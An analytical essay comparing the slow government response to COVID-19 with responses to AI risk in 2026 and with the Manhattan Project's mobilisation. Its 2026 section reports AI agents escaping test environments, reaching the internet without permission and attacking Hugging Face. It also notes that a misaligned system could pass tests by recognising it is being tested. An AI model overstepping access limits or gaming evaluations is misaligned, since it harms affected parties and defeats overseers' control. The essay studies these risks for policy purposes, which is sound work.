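On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. It had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. On 11 January a Chinese team published the genome of the virus, which allowed laboratories anywhere to design a test without a sample. Thailand reported the first case outside China two days later.

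On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, who led a team of experts for the Chinese government, confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading from person to person. China closed off Wuhan on 23 January. The emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) met that week but was divided over whether to declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one, its highest formal alarm at the time, on 30 January. At that point it knew of 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China.

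Governments had a usable warning by 23 January, when China closed Wuhan, because it was unlikely to close a city of that size over a minor illness. Six of the first 41 hospital patients described in *The Lancet* had died, but the warning was still partial because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus and stayed at home with mild symptoms.

Many governments spent February screening travellers and tracing the contacts of known cases, which had been enough to contain SARS, a related virus, in 2003. People with SARS rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick ended the chain of infection, according to an account that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence. The new virus also spread from people who felt well.

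According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, chaired none of the February meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and work slowed during the school half-term holiday. On 21 February doctors in northern Italy found an outbreak that had been growing unnoticed. Italy closed off 11 towns within days and announced a national lockdown on 9 March.

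The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. States were issuing stay-at-home orders by about 23 March, which *Forecasting and modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in the USA* counts as day 62 after the first recorded American case. The British government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March, 63 days after Zhong's announcement.

Most of Britain's delay came before the scale of the outbreak was clear. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The government took three days from then to issue advice and ten to order a lockdown, but recognising the scale of the outbreak had taken more than seven weeks. The Inquiry blames a shortage of tests, misleading assurances from the health department and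 a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared.

Poor detection cannot fully explain the delay. Presenting the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, said the governments of the United Kingdom knew that up to 80 percent of people would catch the virus in their reasonable worst case. They still did not speed up their response. By the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

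### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's health officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December, the day of the first notice. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, before Taiwan had a confirmed case. Within a few weeks it had banned mask exports, rationed masks at home and linked travel records to health insurance records so doctors could see which patients had been to China. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

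South Korea found its first case at about the same time as the United States. On 27 January, when the country had four cases, officials met about 20 diagnostics companies and promised to approve tests quickly. The regulator approved the first test on 4 February. Two weeks later an outbreak began at a church in Daegu, and by the end of February the country was finding as many as 900 new cases a day. Mass testing and contact tracing brought the daily count below 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

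South Korea began carrying out its response before there was agreement on how bad the epidemic would be. If the virus had died out, the country would have wasted only some test kits.

Taiwan and South Korea both had experience of deadly coronavirus outbreaks. SARS killed people in Taiwan in 2003, and MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. After MERS, South Korea changed its law so that the regulator could approve tests in an emergency. Formal measures of readiness were a poorer guide than this experience to how countries would respond to COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, which graded 195 countries in October 2019, ranked the United States first, Britain second and South Korea ninth.

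The successes of Taiwan and South Korea don't show that speed alone was responsible. Taiwan is an island, which makes its borders easier to control, and people in both places were used to wearing masks. But South Korea's outbreak in Daegu was larger than any that Britain or the United States had detected by then, so it did not simply avoid the virus.

### The first American test kits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test in January. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 4 February, the same day that South Korea approved its first test. The CDC then sent kits to public health laboratories in the states.

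Each laboratory first had to try the kit on samples that contained no virus. Many got a positive signal from one of the kit's three components, so they could not trust the results and had to keep sending patients' samples to the CDC in Atlanta. The CDC later found that it had contaminated one component and that a design flaw made another react with itself.

Other laboratories could have made their own tests, since the genome was public and German scientists had already published a working test. But because the government had declared a public health emergency, hospital and university laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation before using tests of their own. This requirement was meant to protect patients from inaccurate tests, but it left the country dependent on a single faulty kit. On 26 February the authorities let laboratories use the kit without the faulty component, and on 29 February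 the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to begin using their own tests before it had reviewed them.

The CDC also reserved its scarce tests mainly for people who had been to China or had been in contact with a known patient, so it could not find infections without such a link. By the end of February it had reported testing fewer than 500 people, not counting those it had brought home from abroad, while South Korea had tested more than 90,000.

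Because the effort to provide tests failed, officials detected few cases, and the low count made stronger action look unnecessary.

### Estimates of what earlier action would have saved

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response for the WHO, concluded that the WHO could have declared its emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because the declaration had not moved most governments to act. In November 2025, Hallett used the same words about Britain.

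Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University (2020) modelled the effect of the delay on US deaths. They used reported cases, deaths and people's movements to estimate how fast the virus had spread in each county, then ran the model again with the same fall in transmission one or two weeks earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, a fall one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May, or 55 percent. A fall two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83 percent.

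The UK Inquiry gives a similar figure, citing modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Garden Court North, whose lawyers represent bereaved families, puts the reduction at 48 percent in *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*. The Inquiry's figure matches a 2021 study by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, in which an earlier lockdown reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The study's 95 percent range for the lower number was 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 deaths.

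These effects are smaller than the delay formula predicts. With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies an epidemic by five, so acting a week earlier should prevent 80 percent of the deaths. A 55 percent reduction corresponds to a doubling time of about six days, and 48 percent to more than seven. Growth had probably begun to slow before the orders, because people were already changing their behaviour.

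### How much the orders themselves did

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to count visits to more than two million American businesses, comparing places with different rules within the same metropolitan area. Visits fell by 60 percent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Most people stayed away because they feared the virus.

The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths in Britain and inferred that fatal infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, a model that attributes the whole decline to the lockdown overestimates the effect of locking down a week earlier.

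This is a serious objection to the figure of 23,000, but a weaker one to acting sooner. If infections fell because of the advice of 16 March, giving that advice on 9 March would probably have saved many lives. Fear also depends partly on what officials tell people, and residents who hear in February that the risk is low have little reason to stay at home.

Voluntary caution may not have been enough, either. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a complaint, made the day before the British lockdown, that Londoners were ignoring the advice or found it unclear, and that shopping areas were busy. Such complaints show that some people were still going out, but not how many had stopped.

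### The case for waiting

Lockdowns did great harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) lists a 10 percent fall in national output in 2020, more mental illness, lost schooling and other diseases left untreated. Lockdown orders did not cause all of this harm, since frightened people would have stayed at home anyway. The Inquiry rejects the view that Britain should not have locked down in March, but concludes that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The harm from lockdown is therefore a reason to begin milder measures sooner, though nobody can be sure they would have been enough.

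Governments can also impose strict measures too early. If people will tolerate them for only a few weeks, the epidemic may resume when they end, with nearly everyone still susceptible. A British modelling study, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, notes that measures imposed everywhere on the same day can come too early for some places and too late for others. The argument against acting early depends on how long people will put up with restrictions, which officials tended to underestimate in March 2020.

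The best reason to wait is to learn more before doing something disruptive. Suppose a new virus has a 20 percent chance of being deadly and an 80 percent chance of being harmless. A lockdown does 100 units of harm. If the virus is deadly, locking down today still leaves 20 units of harm from past infections, and that harm doubles with every three days of delay.

- Locking down today costs 100, plus 20 percent of 20, which is 104.
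- Waiting a week multiplies the harm by five, to 100. If the government knows by then whether the virus is deadly, it locks down only if it has to, and the expected cost is 20 percent of 200, which is 40.
- Waiting two weeks multiplies the harm by 25, to 500. The expected cost is 20 percent of 600, which is 120.

With these invented figures, waiting one week is well worth it, but waiting two weeks is worse than acting at once. Both results assume that the government uses the time to find out how dangerous the virus is. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers even this assumption unrealistic for a virus that spreads as quickly as this one did, because the government has to decide before it has had time to learn.

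Britain and the United States waited far longer than two weeks, and for most of that time they lacked the tests they needed to find out how far the virus had spread. Building up testing in January would have cost little compared with a lockdown.

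## Whether the pandemic response predicts the response to AI

The best-known comparison between the pandemic and AI likens the present to February 2020. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, used it in his essay *Something Big Is Happening* (February 2026), and Sam Altman has used it too. The claim is that people close to AI can already see an enormous change coming while most others think the talk is overblown, just as most Europeans and Americans thought talk of the virus was overblown a few weeks before the lockdowns.

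The comparison to February 2020 gets attention, but people who raise an alarm usually feel that they are living in that month, even when the alarm turns out to be false. The comparison also doesn't predict what governments or companies will do once they notice the threat. Victoria Krakovna's 2020 argument does, and the events of 2026 allow a first test of it.

### Krakovna's argument

The hope behind a slow AI takeoff is that weaker systems will cause trouble first, giving people a chance to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) argued that most of the world's institutions had all three opportunities during the pandemic and wasted them.

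Most health authorities failed to adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the methods developed on those systems fail. This part of the argument fits Europe and America better than Taiwan and South Korea, which did use their experience.

Most Western governments also wasted at least a month of warning, although experts had predicted such an outbreak for years. Krakovna considered this a bad sign for AI because the precautions, such as stocking up on protective equipment, were cheap and the danger was familiar, whereas the dangers of advanced AI are harder to picture.

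People were also slow to agree that the virus was dangerous. In March 2020 people were still calling it "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI, partly because people tend to stop counting an achievement as real AI once a machine has managed it.

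She concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions exist before general AI arrives. Upheaval from weaker AI might produce such institutions, or it might overwhelm the existing ones.

Krakovna's conclusion depends on why institutions failed in 2020. If they are bad at acting on any danger they have not recently faced, they will probably fail with AI too. Their failure is weaker evidence about AI if it happened because they lacked particular things, such as a working test. Krakovna called her post fairly speculative and said the pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only slightly.

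She also wrote, in the discussion of her post, that the response during 2020 is most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while readiness before 2020 is most relevant to a slower one. A country could do well at one and badly at the other. South Korea had prepared by changing its law after MERS, years before it needed to approve a test quickly.

In a later comment, Krakovna wrote that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and that several countries had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to those they have faced, and that they could learn from limited AI disasters.

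### What Shah and Barnett objected to

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the pandemic was a poor guide to a slow takeoff. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah expected decision-makers to have several years in a slow takeoff, so a two-month delay would matter much less.

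An epidemic that doubles every three days would double 20 times in 60 days if nothing slowed it. At the recent rates METR measured (see the previous section), the length of task that AI can complete would go through only about half to two-thirds of one doubling in that time. This comparison slightly understates how quickly an AI threat could grow, because copies of an agent can multiply much faster than its abilities improve.

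Shah also saw a drawback in the slower pace. The pandemic put governments into a crisis mode in which they made decisions quickly, and AI might never put them into that mode. Warning signs could lead to some action, but none that addressed the risk of extinction.

Shah's other main objection was that governments in 2020 were trying to limit the damage from a virus that already existed, whereas alignment researchers hope to study failures in weak AI systems and so prevent them in powerful ones. He expected the effects of misalignment to change greatly as AI improves, but its causes to stay much the same. On this view, the fair comparison is with what the world did to prevent pandemics before COVID-19, judged by what people knew then. Krakovna replied that governments could have done more to prevent pandemics too, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety.

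Another participant doubted that weak systems would reveal every problem worth solving. Shah answered with the example of an AI that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to go round in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The lesson people draw from this could be as narrow as how to fix one level of one game, which would leave them unprepared for the next system, or as broad as how to stop AI systems from failing to do what people want, which would solve the whole problem. Real lessons fall somewhere in between, and the two did not agree on where.

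Shah had also suggested that COVID-19 brought many new problems, such as a shortage of masks in every country at once, and that AI would bring fewer. The forum member Raemon replied that the failures had been straightforward and easy to foresee. Shah conceded that institutions had failed even at known problems, so novelty could not excuse their failures. He stood by his points about time and prevention, and said that in a slow takeoff the probability of extinction was below 80 percent and probably below 50, simply because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

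Raemon predicted that in reasonably good outcomes, technology companies full of specialists would make most of the decisions, so the failures would come from company politics. About two years before the decisive change, several companies would have similar technology. Some would be as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore had been, while others would fail to slow down.

Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic resembled a fast AI takeoff rather than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to. He argued that the virus appeared without warning and changed the world within weeks, as a powerful AI would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, he said, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Another member replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning.

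Krakovna agreed, and doubted that visible effects would make people expect far more powerful AI. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some people would take the risk more seriously and others would point out that their robot wasn't trying to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to grow steadily, with no widespread consensus until relatively late.

### Judging by the whole pandemic

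All of them were writing in the middle of 2020. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post from near the end of the crisis, draws on the whole pandemic and reaches a milder conclusion. It argues that crises usually have middling outcomes, so forecasters should give less weight to both extinction and triumphs such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

The post also predicts that AI will remain even after a disaster that kills millions. Governments could not eliminate the virus even though it had no benefits, and AI has benefits that people will want to keep. Safety would therefore depend on partial fixes that are good enough. Public debate would fill with misinformation as the subject became political, a concern Wei Dai had already raised in reply to Krakovna.

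A commenter objected that the median outcome might be extinction. In one set of invented probabilities, humanity has a 48 percent chance of a good future with partly aligned AI and a 1 percent chance of dying out. In another, the chance of extinction or worse is 97 percent. Advice to expect the median outcome is reassuring in the first case but useless in the second. We can't tell from the pandemic which set is closer to the truth, because COVID-19 was never likely to kill everyone. The post's prediction about politics is easier to test, and events in 2026 fit it fairly well.

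### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It warns that AI research may soon become automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown.

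The signatories asked for preparations, not for the slowdown itself. The equivalent in 2020 would have been building testing capacity before an outbreak. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so the concern extended beyond junior staff.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). The company paused some internal work while it introduced stricter safeguards, and it also put off Astra's wider release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026).

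Eleven days later OpenAI explained its actions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face breach and, separately, the early test results for Astra. Its measures were better security for research environments, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more work on alignment.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the whole industry to slow down. He was worried about the Hugging Face breach, and also that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

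Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

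If he is right, much of the research on controlling advanced AI has to wait for AI that resembles it, whereas a government can buy masks ten years before a pandemic. This excuses some of the delay before 2026, but not the lack of outside inspectors, secure test systems or legal powers, which companies and governments could have prepared in 2023.

The other company heads reacted the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay within about an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

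They had agreed on a direction but not on what "slow" meant. Vonk pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026) that only one of Amodei's three steps was a commitment. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including a desk, a badge and a laptop. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, were requests. Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

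David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know the campaign was a bid to capture the regulators or an "election-season psyop".

Anthropic partly met that challenge on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

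A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI to making it safe. That could matter more than the delay, because the researchers may stay in their new jobs after January.

Six weeks is a long time in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is less than an eighth of the extra year he had said could greatly reduce the risk, and it applies to only one company.

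On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal titled *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

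Amodei likewise wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. Both statements fit Shah's expectation that people would refuse to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible. But each company would decide for itself whether the condition had been met, with a competitor perhaps a few months behind.

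In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He objects that the company speeds up the race to superintelligence by staying at the front of it, although it stays there partly to set a good example. He supports some of Amodei's proposals, including that any federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

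### What governments did

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

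That month the White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. With the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress pressed the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. But on 30 November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain.

Vonk mentions that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 model pulled early in the summer, a more forceful step than the September accord. If this is true, American officials can stop a model quickly when they want to, and the accord was mild by choice.

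The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, so it had binding powers available within two weeks of OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

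The Commission has taken longer to use them. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law does not apply to the tests because of an exemption for research. If they are right, the EU's early preparations did not cover testing, which is when the agents escaped.

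### How long the responses took

Measuring a response lag requires a starting date. The public had a usable warning by 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach.

| Response | Date | Days after 21 July | Binding on the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | 7 August | 17 | No, its own decision |
| Heads of four leading developers endorse a slower pace | 12 September | 53 | No |
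| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | No |
| Anthropic announces its training delay | 30 November | 132 | No, its own decision |
| Reuters relays news of planned EU investigations | 4 December | 136 | Not yet |

These figures give only a rough idea of cause and effect. The test results for Astra contributed to OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic says no incident caused its delay. The starting date also makes OpenAI's response look faster, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. Counted from then, OpenAI took about ten weeks to pause anything.

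The White House took 70 days to act, compared with 63 between Zhong Nanshan's announcement and the British lockdown. But the British government ordered most of the country to close, while the White House obtained a promise from companies, which they could break without penalty.

The delay probably did less damage with AI. At METR's recent doubling times, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 in 70 days, and by a factor of 2 to 2.8 in the 132 days before Anthropic's announcement.

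The lag is more than three years if it is counted from the calls for a pause in 2023. Counting from then gives the better measure of readiness, which Krakovna thought most relevant to a slow takeoff. By that measure, the United States did badly and the EU somewhat better.

### Krakovna or Shah

Companies learned from one another's failures. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found incidents of its own, and Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. OpenAI had failed to bring its own early warnings together, which was the sort of company failure Raemon had predicted. The AI companies had to apply their lessons within weeks and partly did so, whereas health ministries had failed to apply the lessons of SARS after 17 years.

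Consensus came sooner than Krakovna feared, at least among the people building AI. Four rival companies endorsed a slowdown in one day, after an incident in which nobody was hurt. Events also supported Barnett's expectation that the effects of AI would be hard to miss. But the White House did not agree, and Sacks suspected an election trick, which shows how quickly the subject became partisan. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the companies' agreement in September 2026 may also turn out to have come late.

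The response to the warning signs is the weakest part of the record. By early December, the only slowing was a partial pause at OpenAI and a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic. The rest of the response was mostly statements, plans and voluntary promises.

In March 2020, many people acted before officials did, and families that stayed at home protected themselves. An AI company that delays a model loses business to its competitors and is no safer from an accident at another company. Voluntary caution can therefore do less about AI than it did about the virus, so delay by governments matters more.

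Shah was right that a two-month delay would be tolerable, and the companies have done some of the preventive work he hoped for. He was too pessimistic in doubting that warning signs would prompt action on the gravest risks, since Amodei and Altman both named loss of human control as a reason to set limits. Krakovna was right about governments, which have mostly recognised the danger but taken few adequate measures, as they did in February 2020. Her stronger conclusion, that a slow takeoff may be hardly safer than a fast one, does not follow, because a fast takeoff would have left no time for even the modest steps taken in 2026.

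The evidence so far is a few incidents at a few companies, and none of them forced anyone to give up much. Anthropic's delay will be a better test in January, when the company has to decide whether its next model meets the higher standard or whether to keep waiting while its rivals train theirs.

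## Rapid mobilisation: the Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian help, tested its first atomic bomb less than seven years after two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Governments have so far responded to the AI incidents of 2026 mostly with statements and voluntary promises. The project shows that a state can move much faster once it decides to, but the United States took more than two years to decide.

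| Phase | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Low-priority research | 2 August 1939 (Einstein's letter) to 9 October 1941 (Roosevelt backs faster research) | 26 months |
| Transition to a wartime project | 9 October 1941 to 17 September 1942 (General Groves takes charge) | 11 months |
| Crash programme | 17 September 1942 to 16 July 1945 (the Trinity test) | 34 months |

### A first grant of $6,000

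In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped him draft. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable, and urged the government to support research because Germany appeared to be doing so. Roosevelt was preoccupied with Europe, and more than two months passed before his friend Alexander Sachs could present the letter to him.

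According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt hesitated over the money but agreed the next morning at breakfast. He appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government first spent money on the subject in February 1940, giving $6,000 for materials for a chain-reaction experiment at Columbia University.

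Szilard later thought the committee's slowness had delayed the project by a year, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Manhattan Project* (2024). He was not a neutral judge, and the warning was still incomplete. Enrico Fermi, who ran the Columbia experiment with him, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Only about 1 uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which is chemically identical and nearly the same weight, so the two are extremely difficult to separate. A single laboratory machine of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

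### How much uranium a bomb needs

When an atom splits in a lump of uranium, it releases neutrons, which either split more atoms or escape through the surface. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, the chain reaction grows on its own. Early estimates of the critical mass for ordinary uranium were many tonnes, far more than an aircraft could carry.

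In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of pure uranium-235. Their estimate was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium). But even the amount actually needed was small enough for an aircraft to carry, and engineers could imagine a factory that produced it.

The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine whether an atomic bomb could be built. Its report, which reached Washington in draft in July 1941, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had just given a much vaguer answer, telling Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, that a bomb was possible at some point but certainly not before 1945. The Americans were right about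 the date, which the British had put two years too early, but the British report persuaded people because it contained a specific plan.

Briggs had also been receiving papers from the MAUD Committee and locking them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the committee, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody was responding. He pressed the committee's case on Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading physics laboratory at Berkeley, and Lawrence pressed it on others. Bush already had the draft report, so Oliphant's visit mattered mostly because it won over American scientists whom Bush trusted.

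Bush, who reported directly to Roosevelt, described the British findings to him on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible on research but not to begin production without permission. Frisch and Peierls had done the decisive calculation 19 months earlier, so most of the 26-month lag occurred while their result was being passed from Birmingham to an official who could see the president.

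Even then Roosevelt had approved only research. Two months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States entered the war, and money stopped being a constraint. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence".

### From Groves to Trinity

The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942, and the project's first commander delayed buying a Tennessee site that the scientists wanted. Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, replaced him on 17 September. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for the project's materials.

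The scientists were considering four ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235, using magnets, porous barriers or centrifuges. The fourth used a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which method was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuges, whose parts kept failing, and ordered full-sized plants for the other three methods. They skipped the small pilot plants that engineers would normally build first to find mistakes.

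If each of the three remaining methods had a 40 percent chance of working in time, and their problems were unrelated, the chance that all three would fail was 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, compared with 60 percent for one method alone. In 2020, by contrast, the whole United States depended on a single government COVID-19 test kit, which was faulty.

Groves also ordered work to begin before the science was settled. On 1 December 1942 he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production, although the company thought it unlikely that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

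Groves had the White House's support and answered to a small committee. Copper was too scarce for the magnets, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead. Because the programme was secret, Congress never debated it. Gosling calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

By the end of the war, Groves had spent about $2.2 billion, more than 360,000 times the first grant. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the project directly employed over 125,000 people at its peak and cost less than the B-29 bomber, which cost about $3 billion.

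Developing several methods in parallel proved useful in a way nobody had planned. None of the uranium plants could do all the enrichment quickly, so Groves used them in sequence, each further enriching what the last had produced. He also added a plant based on a fourth separation method, which the Uranium Committee had dismissed in 1940. In 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discovered that plutonium from a reactor would explode too early in the simple bomb they had designed. They switched to a harder design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and tested it successfully at Trinity, in the New Mexico desert.

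### A crash programme for AI safety

People who want to prevent a loss of control could copy the Manhattan Project by putting the same effort into making AI safe. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a crash programme can work only once scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions precisely, as nuclear physicists could by 1942. A hundred thousand workers could not have built a bomb in 1935, because nobody had discovered fission. The paper is about building human-level AI, but the condition applies equally to making it safe.

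By this standard, much of alignment research isn't ready for rapid mobilisation. Researchers don't agree on what would prove that a powerful AI system has the aims its developers intended. The Trinity test showed within seconds that the bomb worked, but a misaligned system might pass every test because it recognised that it was being tested.

Other safety work looks more like the engineering of 1942. Companies know what a properly isolated test system should do, and poor isolation contributed to the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also improve monitoring, protect model weights from theft and practise shutting agents down. A government could fund several competing approaches to each of these problems in parallel, as Groves did with uranium enrichment.

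Money would not be the main obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost the equivalent of about $30 billion to $50 billion today. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) cites an estimate that investment in AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. At that rate, the industry would spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's cost every 9 to 14 days.

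Time is a more serious problem. A safety programme that began in December 2026 and took 34 months would finish in October 2029, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz includes in her review, rejects the idea of leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite its security, and he expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have very little time for safety.

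### Racing a rival that had dropped out

The Manhattan Project can also be an analogue for the AI race itself, in which the mobilisation creates the danger. In this comparison, the bomb builders' motive matters more than their speed.

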